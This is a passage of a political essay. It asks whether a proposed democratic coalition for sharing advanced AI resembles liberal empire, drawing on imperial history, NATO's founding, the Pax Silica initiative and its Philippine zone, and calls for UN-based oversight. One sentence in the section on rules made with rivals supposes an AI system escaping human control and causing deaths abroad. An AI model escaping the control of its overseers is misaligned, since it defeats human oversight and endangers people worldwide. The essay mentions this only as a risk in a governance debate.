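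The early liberals had different reasons for that restraint, and Amodei's proposals address some of them better than others. In France, Benjamin Constant worried that a democratic nation loses liberty at home when it holds subjects abroad. Amodei has a similar worry, and it has grown, which is the reverse of the drift that Pitts describes. In 2024 he looked forward to an "eternal 1991", but by January 2026 he ranked democracies second among the actors he feared might misuse AI.

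Burke objected to the "arbitrary and unaccountable power" that colonizers had over their subjects. Amodei's safeguards mostly limit what member governments may do to their own citizens, and people outside the coalition get no comparable protection from those governments. Bentham held that people are the best judges of their own interests, and that attempts to improve them from above were unjust and would fail. Voluntary membership partly answers this objection, since each government decides for itself whether to join. But the founding members would set the standards before later members joined.

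Forman-Barzilai suggests that what Pitts calls Smith's respect for distant peoples may have been closer to indifference, since Smith was mainly concerned with order at home. If so, an advocate of the proposals could fairly say that a coalition offering medicines to the world cares more about distant peoples than Smith did.

### Mantena on changing the justification

Mill had promised that despotic rule would prepare India for self-government. Mantena's dissertation, *Alibis of Empire* (2004), which became a book in 2010, describes how late imperial thinkers stopped believing this and came to doubt that anyone could transform native society at all. The British stayed despite this doubt and justified their rule on other grounds.

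Srikantan (2012), in a review of *Alibis of Empire*, writes that British thinkers and officials gave up the goal of self-government after the judge James Fitzjames Stephen sharply criticized Mill's idea of improvement and much of northern India rebelled in 1857. The jurist Henry Maine offered a new picture of India as a traditional society of families and villages that liberal reforms were damaging. In this view, the natives needed protection from rapid change, and the British would protect them by ruling through custom. Mahmood Mamdani explains in *What is a tribe* (London Review of Books) that this indirect rule aimed to reproduce difference as custom.

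Mantena (2007), in *The crisis of liberal imperialism*, finds it paradoxical that moral arguments for empire receded just as British expansion reached its greatest extent. But the older promise was still remembered. Chatterjee (2011), in *The Curious Career of Liberalism in India*, calls it a "long-standing myth" that early British liberals foretold modern India's history by predicting that enlightened despotism would prepare its people.

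Applied to an AI coalition, Mantena's thesis is a prediction, because no promise has yet had time to fail. Suppose the members begin sharing advanced models in 2029 in return for safeguards against repression, and ten years later several of the recipients are as repressive as before. If Mantena is right, the leading states would keep their control over access and justify it differently, perhaps by saying that these countries can't keep their data centres secure.

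A critic might see the start of this shift in Amodei's case for denying chips to China. He has supported the policy since 2024, but its purpose has moved from military superiority and the promotion of democracy towards buying time for a slowdown. This is weak evidence, because a policy can have two good reasons, Aschenbrenner gave the safety reason in June 2024, before Amodei's first essay appeared, and Amodei explained openly what had changed his mind about slowing down. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, looks more like late empire as Mantena describes it, since it organizes access to the inputs to AI without asking its members to give up repression at home.

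It is also unclear when to expect the pattern. Srikantan complains that Mantena describes the turn to cultural difference without really explaining why liberalism would lead to it.

### What critics of the AI proposals object to

Critics of the AI proposals seldom start from this scholarship. Of those considered here, only Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias base their argument on a comparison with colonialism, and they write about AI companies' use of data. The others object mainly to American pressure on allies, militarism, corporate authority and exclusion. None of these critics compares the liberal defence of empire step by step with the case for a democratic coalition.

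In May 2026, Steve Howell, a journalist and former adviser to the Labour politician Jeremy Corbyn, called Pax Silica a "cartel". Britain had signed up in December 2025, and he could find only one mention of it in Parliament, a written question. Howell says the United States tends to treat its allies as "rivals or vassals". His best evidence is criticism of the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" by the Atlantic Council, a think tank he describes as pro-Washington. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and put many members of the European Union under harsher restrictions than the closest US allies.

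Howell also mentions a controversy over whether the United States might have sovereignty over a 4,000-acre technology city in the Philippines, its former colony. US sovereignty there would be closer to formal empire than anything in Amodei's essays, but Howell presents it only as a possibility.

Howell is less convincing on Amodei, whose 2024 essay he treats as the thinking behind Pax Silica. The essay predates the initiative by fourteen months, and Howell's evidence for the link is their resemblance. He also asserts that "promoting democracy" means regime change, but that meaning is not in the passage he quotes. His point about membership is stronger. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, so a country can evidently join without being a democracy. India belongs too, which suggests that one of Stuenkel's reluctant democracies will join an American-led group if the terms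 suit it.

Towards the end, Howell quotes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which makes the same objection Clemenceau made to Ferry when it rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (2026) responds to Amodei's January essay. It calls his division of the world into democracies and autocracies "Manichean" and argues that he is asking the wrong question, because authoritarianism concerns how a state treats its own people, while foreigners need to know whether it is aggressive. It considers the United States the greater danger by that test, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the recent capture of Venezuela's president. It also warns that arming for defence can look like aggression to a rival, and that the word "entente" recalls the alliances that went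 to war in 1914.

The distinction between autocracy and aggression is sound. Advocates still need to show why a government that represses its own people would endanger other countries. Amodei argues that AI could give a government far more power over other countries than it has ever had. If so, a peaceful record under weaker technology might be a poor guide to how a government would behave, though that applies to democracies as well. But Current Affairs keeps Amodei's two sides and reverses their ranking, calling China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor" than the United States.

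Barkett compares how two leaders of AI companies describe the future, Amodei in "Machines of Loving Grace" and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in "The Intelligence Age", published a few weeks earlier. He reads both essays as "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term scholars of science and technology use for shared public visions of the good future that a technology will bring. The most prominent beneficiaries in these essays are people suffering from disease and poverty in the developing world. Barkett describes them as "objects of the imaginary's beneficence", with no part in deciding what the technology should be or which risks are acceptable.

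He also identifies a "humanitarian pivot", in which the argument becomes that holding back would let the suffering of the world's poorest people continue. Anyone with doubts then has to justify that suffering. Ferry put his opponents in a similar position when he said that French and British protectorates would fight the slave trade.

Barkett cites postcolonial scholars, but he objects to the authority of private companies that answer to no electorate, and he says his findings are "not evidence of bad faith". Some of his readings are hard to test. For example, he argues that Amodei makes Anthropic seem indispensable by hardly mentioning it, but frequent mentions would have supported the same conclusion. His complaint about who was consulted doesn't depend on such readings. An essayist can imagine the future of sub-Saharan Africa without anyone's permission, but a coalition that turned the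 essay into policy would need a better answer to that complaint.

Vashistha (2026), who teaches computing at Cornell, makes the complaint about exclusion most directly. His *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarizes his figures. The United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 percent, and all other countries together 18 percent. The Carnegie Endowment found that three-quarters of the over 10,000 people it studied who published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2025 worked for American or Chinese employers.

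Vashistha blames the rivalry between the two countries, so a Chinese lead would not satisfy him either. But his figures are a problem for the coalition's advocates, because the 18 percent covers Japan, Britain and the whole European Union, so many prospective members are themselves among the countries with little say.

Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, consider colonialism more than a metaphor. They define it by a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and by the mindset that justifies the seizure. Today those assets include the work of writers, artists and musicians, which AI companies use to train their models, and the land and natural resources that the companies' infrastructure consumes. The historian Quinn Slobodian objects that "colonialism" can only be a loose metaphor here, and that the term distracts from ordinary capitalism.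 Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world, and say they are tracing the colonial history behind its present stage.

Whoever is right, the dispute is about what companies take. A company can take a novelist's work for its training set whether she lives in Chicago or Lagos, and a Chinese company could do so whether or not a democratic coalition existed.

### Where the charge is strongest

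The critics' claims bear on different steps of the liberal case for empire.

| Step | Objection to the AI proposals | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| We are more advanced | Advocates turn a difference between countries into a rank | Mehta, Current Affairs |
| Our lead will benefit others | The beneficiaries had no part in defining the benefit | Barkett |
| If we hold back, someone worse will act | An autocracy is not necessarily an aggressor | Current Affairs |
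| Our authority is temporary | Leading states can find new reasons to keep their power | Mantena |
| So we may decide for them | Technical power gives no right to govern, and most countries have no say | Howell, quoting the Pope; Vashistha |

The first step is right that the coalition's countries are ahead in chips. The objection to it applies only if advocates treat that lead as a sign of better judgement, which they can avoid by basing their case on courts and elections. The critics' objection to the second step is weaker than Clemenceau's was. He could point to conquest, alcohol and opium, whereas a cure for malaria would be a benefit whoever had planned it. The third step depends on what China's government would do with powerful AI, which we can't learn from a comparison with 1885.

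The fourth step is more vulnerable. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he gives no date and names no outsider who could declare the sharing overdue.

The charge is strongest on the fifth step. Amodei says that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing modern marines. If so, whoever allocates the chips also decides which other countries will be able to defend themselves, and most of those countries have no vote on it. Advocates will reply that the coalition decides nothing for outsiders, because declining to sell chips to a country is not the same as governing it. That is true of ordinary trade, but it becomes less convincing the more decisive AI turns out to be, which is also what strengthens the case for having a coalition. A critic can make this argument without accusing anyone of feeling superior.

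### The charge of commercial interest

Several critics add that the people promoting these proposals stand to profit from them. Current Affairs says that Amodei gains from exaggerating what AI can do, and that an arms race would be "very profitable" for his company. Howell notes that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir from 2023 to 2025. Helberg also founded a lobby group whose sponsors include Palantir, Google and Nvidia. Barkett observes that neither Altman's essay nor Amodei's mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and argues that the humanitarian framing makes a commercial interest look like a public one. Ferry was more open about the commercial motive, and told the Chamber that French industry needed outlets.

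All three policies that Anthropic requested in May 2026 would serve its commercial interests. Tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors, action against distillation would make its models harder to copy, and export promotion would enlarge the market for American AI. But some of Amodei's other proposals could cost the company money, including a government power to block unsafe models and a slower pace of development. The other side has commercial interests too, since Nvidia stands to profit from the chip sales to China that Amodei wants to stop.

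Anthropic's interest in the outcome does not refute its argument, but it should affect how much readers take on trust. Readers can check the company's figures for Huawei's chip production against other estimates. They have much less evidence for judging its claims about what its unreleased models will soon be able to do, so it is reasonable to give those claims somewhat less weight.

Mill had an interest of this kind, since he worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which Amodei cites as a warning about corporate power. Prevost and Sharpe (2024), in *Liberal Politics and Empire*, note that Mehta reassessed Mill's thought with that position in mind. Mill's salary is a good reason to be careful with his account of what the Company achieved in India, but it doesn't settle whether one people may govern another for its own good.

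## The reply that the coalition is an invited alliance and not an empire

Defenders of the coalition can reply that its advocates don't propose to govern another people. Ferry wanted protectorates, and France sent soldiers to get them, whereas Amodei wants an agreement among governments that any of them can decline to join. On this view, the coalition resembles NATO, which has also had one member far stronger than the rest, and critics who call the coalition imperial mistake unequal power among its members for rule by the strongest.

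### The differences from empire

Defenders can claim seven differences between the coalition and an empire. Amodei states three in his June 2026 essay, and the other four are inferences from it.

| Difference from empire | Stated or inferred | Basis in the June 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep their sovereignty | Stated | Each nation retains full authority over its own affairs |
| Entry is open to states that meet the standards | Stated | The coalition starts with democracies and progressively welcomes others |
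| Rules against repression bind the leading states too | Stated | All members must have safeguards like those proposed for the United States |
| The coalition annexes nobody | Inferred | Members are sovereign states |
| It does not administer foreign subjects | Inferred | Members run their own affairs |
| It has no racial criterion | Inferred | Entry depends on a government's alignment and conduct |
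| Members may leave | Inferred | Sovereign states can usually leave the bodies they join |

The essay promises members full authority over their own affairs, so it is safe to infer that the coalition would not annex or administer them. It makes no such promise to states outside the coalition, but nothing in it suggests a wish to annex them.

The proposed coalition has no racial criterion, so it avoids the ugliest part of Ferry's argument. This difference is a weaker answer to Mill, who did not rank societies by race.

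The right to leave is the weakest of the inferences. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Lawyers could argue that an alliance is that kind of treaty, but it would be simpler to include an exit clause, as the founders of NATO did.

Imperial governments judged others by standards of civilization that they believed they already met. The United States does not yet satisfy Amodei's rule against repression, because its law lacks the safeguards he proposes. Read literally, his essay would require the coalition's strongest member to change its own laws before it qualified, whereas Ferry asked nothing like this of France. The rule's practical value depends on whether the other members could hold the United States to it, and Amodei does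 not name any body through which they could.

An older plan was more specific about this. In *Agile Alliances*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie and Fedasiuk proposed ten initiatives on AI for the United States and its allies, from screening foreign investment to sharing data and setting technical standards. For each one they listed the best partners and the existing bodies to work through, such as NATO and the OECD. Both normally decide by consensus, so a small member can hold up a large one. The plan is still an American strategy, with partners chosen for their usefulness to the United States, but much of the work would have gone through bodies where those partners already had a say.

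### What Western Europe asked for

Defenders have a historical model in Western Europe after the Second World War. In *Empire by Invitation*, the Norwegian historian Lundestad (1986) argued that American influence grew more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after 1945. The Soviet Union had little influence beyond its vast border areas, while the United States had influence in most parts of the world. He also argued that Western European governments had often asked the Americans to come.

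European governments first asked for money. Britain sent the economist John Maynard Keynes to Washington in 1945 and got a loan of $3.75 billion, less than it wanted. France got $650 million in 1946. In June 1947 US Secretary of State George Marshall suggested that Europeans draw up a joint recovery programme, and within weeks the British and French foreign ministers had called a conference in Paris. The sixteen governments that took part first estimated their needs at about $28 billion. American officials told them to lower the figure, and Congress eventually provided about $13 billion.

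Western European governments then asked the United States for protection. In January 1948 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed a union of Western European states and pressed the United States to support it. Britain, France and the Low Countries signed a defence treaty in Brussels that March, partly to convince the Americans that Europeans would do their share. Norway feared that the Soviet Union would demand a pact like the one it was imposing on Finland, and asked what help it could expect. The United States had not joined a peacetime alliance outside the Americas since the eighteenth century, and many in Washington hesitated before the country signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the European allies also wanted American divisions and an American supreme commander, and got both.

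This diplomatic record is good evidence of an invitation because the requests often came before the American decisions and went further than the US government wanted to go. Events in Eastern Europe make the evidence more convincing. Czechoslovakia's government accepted an invitation to the Paris conference in July 1947, then withdrew after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow.

Lundestad nevertheless used the word "empire", though he put a question mark after the phrase in his title. He used it broadly, for a hierarchy in which one power is much stronger than the others. A relationship that begins by invitation can still be unequal. Washington had its own reasons for accepting, and it attached conditions. The British loan, for example, required Britain to make sterling freely convertible into dollars. Britain did so in July 1947 and lost reserves so quickly that it had to suspend convertibility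 after five weeks.

By Doyle's stricter definition, Western Europe was closer to hegemony than to empire. Britain's Labour government nationalized the coal mines and the railways while relying on American money, and Washington did not stop it. Defenders of the AI coalition can therefore use Lundestad's evidence without accepting his term "empire", but they can't use it to show that the allies were equals.

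### Why weaker states might accept a leader

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry suggests why such an arrangement could last. He considers a state that emerges from a great war far stronger than any other. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they have reason to resist its leadership or look for other protectors. The leading state can reassure them by joining institutions whose rules and regular consultations make it harder for it to use its power arbitrarily or walk away. In return, they accept its leadership. The leader loses some freedom of action but gets an order that is easier to maintain and may outlast its period of greatest strength.

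Allies also get what Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities". They can argue their case in shared councils and, because the American political system is open, lobby Congress and the press. They often fail, but they learn early what Washington is planning and have a chance to change it.

Ikenberry's theory helps the coalition's advocates because it explains why a leading state might restrain itself out of self-interest, so they don't have to assume that Americans are unusually generous. But the theory depends on institutions that restrain the leader, and the June essay lists six goals without proposing a council to do this.

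The theory also depends on the leader needing its followers. In 1949 the United States needed European bases and European soldiers to help defend them. If AI soon does as much military work as Amodei expects, the leading country may need its allies much less, and would then have less reason to accept limits for their sake. For now, some allies are hard to replace. Chipmakers everywhere depend on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms, so those governments could bargain for real restraints on the United States. A country that offers only its support would have less to bargain with. Allies therefore have a reason to settle the coalition's rules early, while the leader still needs their help.

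In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake describes hierarchy as an exchange. He argues that a dominant state can supply order, such as protection from attack and stable rules for trade, and that subordinate states comply with its wishes because they value that order more than the freedom they give up. On this account, the dominant state has authority as well as power, because its subordinates think they ought to comply. It can lose that authority by abusing it or by failing to supply order.

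Lake tested this on relations with the United States. He measured a country's security subordination by the number of American troops there and its lack of independent alliances, and its economic subordination by its exchange-rate policy and dependence on American trade. More subordinate states tended to spend less of their income on defence, to be more open to trade, and to join American-led coalitions in war more often. One would expect this pattern if states exchanged compliance for order, but it might also appear if governments that already agreed with the United States were more willing both to host its troops and to fight beside them.

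Lake's account only partly supports the coalition's defenders. It shows how unequal states could both gain from a bargain, and the AI coalition would offer a similar one by providing chips, defence and medicines in return for common export controls and limits on repression. But Lake also treats sovereignty as something a state can hand over in pieces, and his scale runs continuously from ordinary diplomacy to empire. The coalition's place on that scale would therefore depend on which decisions members could still make for themselves, not on whether they are called "sovereign states".

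### Who gave the invitation

Cabinets issued most of the invitations of 1945–1952, but parliaments approved the most important of them. The House of Commons voted for the North Atlantic Treaty by 333 to 6 in May 1949. The French National Assembly approved it by 395 to 189, and its opponents included the Communists, who had won more than a quarter of the vote in 1946. In Iceland, which had no army, parliament voted in favour by 37 to 13 while police used tear gas against a crowd outside. Many in the crowd wanted a referendum, but none of the founding states held one.

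The United States also influenced who would be in office to invite it. Before the Italian election of April 1948, Marshall warned that American aid would stop if the Communists won, and the CIA secretly gave money to the Christian Democrats and their allies. The Christian Democrats beat the left by about 17 points, a margin probably too wide for the secret money to explain. Still, an invitation is a somewhat weaker defense when the invited country helped choose the government that issued it.

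In *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake argues that a dominant state usually works through a domestic group that wants similar policies, and helps that group stay in power. Such groups had enough public support to govern democratically in Western Europe, but not in much of Central America, where the United States supported dictators. One could say that "the state" had consented in both regions, but only Western Europe's elections gave some evidence that the people had consented too.

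Western Europeans also consented under threat. Communists took power in Prague in February 1948, and the Soviet Union began blockading West Berlin that June. Fear can make consent hasty, but it doesn't by itself make it worthless. A shopkeeper who hires a guard because there are thieves in the area has made a real choice, while one who pays a guard not to rob him has not. The threat to Western Europe came mainly from Moscow, so its governments were like the first shopkeeper.

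Countries invited to join an AI coalition would have more mixed reasons for joining. A government might fear what China could do with powerful AI, and Amodei thinks it should. But he also wants the coalition to make staying out less attractive, so some of the pressure to join would come from the coalition itself. How much that pressure matters depends on what outsiders would have had without the coalition.

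Members of the North Atlantic alliance could withdraw their consent, which is perhaps the best evidence that it was an invited alliance and not an empire. Article 13 of the treaty lets any party leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for twenty years. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave French soil. Washington was furious, but its troops were gone by the following spring, and France remained a party to the treaty. By contrast, when Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet tanks crushed its government within days.

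An AI coalition could adopt a withdrawal clause like Article 13, preferably one that doesn't make members wait twenty years to leave. De Gaulle was able to send American forces home partly because France had its own army and had tested an atomic bomb in 1960. A country whose armed forces and hospitals ran on its partners' models and chips might have the same legal right but find it much harder to use.

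### States that had invited nobody

The United States behaved very differently in some countries outside the alliance. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the nationalization of the British-owned oil industry. The Shah then ruled with American support for another 25 years. In June 1954 a small force that the CIA had armed and trained drove out Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken uncultivated land from the American-owned United Fruit Company. American officials justified both operations by citing the danger of communism.

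Even these coups had local supporters who wanted American help. The Shah had signed decrees dismissing Mosaddegh, and the Guatemalan exile Carlos Castillo Armas led the force against Árbenz. If an invitation from any local faction were enough, both coups would count as invited. The European case is stronger because the governments that asked for American help had won elections and their parliaments approved the result.

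In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry accepts that the American-led order was uneven, with liberal features among the Western democracies and much cruder, more imperial relations in parts of Latin America and the Middle East. Dwight Eisenhower, who had been NATO's first supreme commander, approved the coups in Iran and Guatemala as president. A government can evidently respect its allies' choices while overriding those of weaker states elsewhere.

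So the history of NATO is good evidence about how the United States might treat members of an AI coalition, but poor evidence about how it might treat countries that stayed out. The North Atlantic Treaty didn't cause the coups, but it didn't prevent them either, and an AI coalition would give its members new means of covert action. Aschenbrenner's promise not to attack covers only countries that accept his bargain, and Amodei's six goals include no promise to leave peaceful outsiders alone. Honest advocates would give up very little by making such a promise, and it would answer much of this objection.

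### Britain's signature

Governments have not built the coalition Amodei describes. The closest thing to it is Pax Silica, which lacks the proposed rule against repression but can still show how governments consent to an American-led group on AI.

Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. The next month, in the written question that Howell found, the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked whether the government planned to support and fund the initiative. The Foreign Office replied that Britain had signed the declaration and that "no financial contribution has been made". Pax Silica has come up in Parliament at least once more, but neither exchange amounted to scrutiny. In a committee hearing whose transcript is on the UK Parliament website, the MP Charlie Maynard included it in a list of minerals schemes "floating about" and asked a witness which of them were most up and running.

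MPs had an obvious opportunity to discuss Pax Silica on 10 March 2026, three months after the signing, when they debated technology sovereignty in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they do not vote. According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science and technology committee, warned that Washington could cut British companies off from cloud services and AI tools by adding them to an export blacklist. Julia Lopez, a Conservative former minister, said that depending on America was not the same risk as depending on China, but that "sensible allies hedge their risks". The minister, Kanishka Narayan, defined technology sovereignty as having enough strategic leverage to ensure continued access to critical inputs. Pax Silica has a similar purpose, but none of them mentioned it.

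Onwurah said that working with others can require some loss of autonomy and can make people more secure, but that it "must not be done without an honest debate". She was thinking of Britain's membership of the European Union. By her standard, the government's consent to Pax Silica was weak. The elected government was entitled to sign, but hardly anyone outside it seems to have considered whether it should.

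The form of the agreement helps to explain this. The Pax Silica declaration is two pages long and has no enforcement mechanism, as the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out. British governments must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but a non-binding declaration is not a treaty, so ministers could sign this one without asking Parliament. Britain could also abandon it at any time without breaking any law.

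Amodei's coalition would probably need more consent than this. Members would have to change their domestic laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in most democracies only a legislature can do that. If the founders wanted an alliance like the one NATO's members formed in 1949, they could also have each parliament vote on the agreement before it took effect. Those votes would take time, which is a drawback for people who think powerful AI is only a year or two away.

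### The Philippine zone

The Philippines signed on to Pax Silica on 16 April 2026, and joining involved more than a declaration. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) reported the American announcement of the 4,000-acre zone that Howell mentions. Bulatlat (2026), a Philippine news site, reported that the announcement did not give the zone's exact location, and that lawmakers and progressive groups opposed joining because they thought it would make the country part of "war production".

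The site is in New Clark City, in Tarlac province. Le (2026), in *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project*, reports the government's estimate that the zone could attract up to $70 billion in investment and create up to 200,000 jobs. Semiconductors are the country's leading export, but Philippine factories mostly assemble, test and package chips, and officials want them to do more valuable work. At full operation, the zone would use 65 to 90 million litres of water a day and up to 3 gigawatts of electricity.

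Beltran (2026) reported in *Philippines’ Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral ‘plunder’*, for the South China Morning Post, that opponents rallied in Manila on 4 July. In November, before President Trump's visit, thousands of students, activists, Indigenous people and others joined protests. The Center for Environmental Concerns, a campaign group that is a party to the dispute, accused the police of violently dispersing a workers' march and arresting protesters in its statement *Environmentalists Stand with Workers, Farmers and Indigenous Peoples against Pax Silica* (2026). If its account is right, the government was making it harder for people to show that they did not consent.

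President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. stood by the decision, arguing that membership would give the Philippines a role in shaping AI technologies (Ayeng, 2026, *Marcos Defends Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub*). The Gulf News commentary *Pax Silica* (2026) dismissed the opposition as "romantic anti-development politics" and argued that policymakers should pursue jobs and skills. Marcos won a clear majority in 2022, four years before the plan existed, so his election isn't evidence that voters wanted the zone. The protests don't show that most Filipinos disagree with him either, since they drew thousands of people in a country of more than 110 million.

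The two sides also disagree about who would govern the land. A column in a Philippine newspaper, OpinYon's *What’s samlang about Pax Silica*, claims that the United States would get the land free for 99 years and apply American common law there. That arrangement would resemble China's nineteenth-century treaty ports, where foreigners answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state agency in charge of the site, denies this claim. Le reports that the agency says it will keep ownership, the land will stay under Philippine jurisdiction, and foreign investors will only be able to lease it.

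The United States may have asked for more. Bombo Radyo, a Philippine broadcaster, quotes Arnold Padilla, a spokesman for a group opposed to the project, as saying that the BCDA rejected an American request for extraterritorial jurisdiction but that negotiations were continuing. If he is right, those who see the coalition as an empire can point out that the United States asked an ally for something empires used to demand, and those who see it as an alliance can point out that a much weaker country was able to refuse.

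The Philippines has refused the United States before. In September 1991 its Senate voted 12 to 11 to reject a treaty extending the American lease on the naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the next year. The Philippine Congress created the BCDA in 1992 to convert former American bases and other military land to civilian use. American forces later returned under new agreements, including one that the government concluded in 2014 without the Senate's approval. The Supreme Court allowed this because it considered the document an executive agreement rather than a treaty. If the agreement on the zone takes the same form, the Senate might not get a vote on it either.

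That agreement was still unsigned in late November. Smith (2026) writes in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that trade officials were aiming for a framework by the end of the year and that the public still had time to shape it, if the government allowed it. The timing matters because Manila can easily drop a two-page declaration, but once companies have signed long leases and built factories, a later government that changed its mind would have to compensate them or break its contracts.

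Even a Senate vote would not settle whether the Philippine government can consent for everyone affected. Members of the Indigenous Aeta community say that the BCDA is already pressing them to leave their ancestral land. The agency replies that the site is public land and that the project will not displace Indigenous communities, but Le has seen a letter in which it told a resident that New Clark City would affect the land they occupied. Antonio Tinio, a member of the House of Representatives, told Le that the number of families affected is in dispute, and that Aeta people have a pending application for recognition of their ancestral domain in the area. A 1997 Philippine law requires the community's free, prior and informed consent for projects on such land. If the government signs before it has ruled on the application, it will have made an agreement with the United States without knowing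 whether it needed the Aeta's consent.

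## The case for rules made with rivals and outsiders

Countries that stay out of the coalition are still exposed to what its members build. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, could kill people in countries that had refused every offer to join, whether it was built in California or Shenzhen. Some critics conclude that a body including rivals and poorer states should make the rules for the most dangerous systems, and that no bloc should set them for the rest of the world. Their argument doesn't depend on the coalition resembling an empire, because they would object to even a well-meaning alliance making these rules without outsiders.

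### Ryan's critique

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, answered Amodei's June essay within the month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan welcomes Amodei's view that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but criticizes the international half of the plan. Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan thinks he leaves out what governments learned from them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with rivals as well as friends. This objection has some force because Amodei himself writes that the strongest AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and that governments might then need stricter rules than he proposes. He does not suggest an international body to apply them.

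Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, and that a coalition of democracies would struggle to achieve either. Verification requires inspectors to see the places where the risks are, including those in countries they don't trust. A coalition without China could test every American model and still know little about the ones trained in Shanghai. Legitimacy requires that those who must follow the rules had some part in shaping them. Ryan thinks poorer countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich ones designed and presented to them. He adds that democracies have more to lose than other states, because they base their authority on letting people take part.

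These two arguments support different arrangements. A treaty between the United States and China could cover most of the world's frontier AI without either government consulting Kenya. It would help greatly with verification but add almost no legitimacy. If companies trained models in rented data centres abroad, inspectors would need help from more governments, but only those hosting the data centres, not all 193 UN members. The case for including every country therefore rests mainly on legitimacy.

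Ryan correctly observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only once, as recipients. But a poor country could also join later, probably after others had written the standards.

Ryan thinks these countries should have more say because they are especially exposed. Many have hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, weak defences against cyberattacks, and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) add, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, that companies that moved telemarketing and IT work to poorer countries might automate it and bring it home. Armed groups could also use AI to fight more destructively, in regions that already have many such groups. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. These forecasts are plausible enough to show that poor countries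 have a great deal at stake. They don't show that a seat on an international body would protect those countries, since a vote on how to test models for biological risk, for example, would not save call-centre jobs in Manila.

Ryan proposes four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly should start a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
2. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting.
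3. Experts in arms control should help to design forms of verification that can work between rivals who distrust each other.
4. A body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition should have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work on this with regional organizations and independent assessors.

The fourth step is by far the most demanding because it would let an international body stop an American company from releasing a model. Ryan does not explain how the body's members would settle disagreements or what they would do if the United States or China ignored them.

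### The calls of autumn 2026

Several governments that Amodei would presumably want in his coalition have asked for something closer to Ryan's plan. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Canada, Germany and Australia signed, as did Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign.

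President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a smaller initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A Dutch government list published the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

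In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration calls verification urgent but leaves oversight to each country's own authorities. The signatories agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no dates, penalties or common limit on how much risk a model may pose. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked enforcement power, which seems right.

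Macron goes further and argues that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can enter markets. A state may regulate what companies sell on its own territory. But if enough large markets did this, a small group of governments and companies would have written rules for many people who had no part in them. Ryan objects to Amodei's coalition for the same reason.

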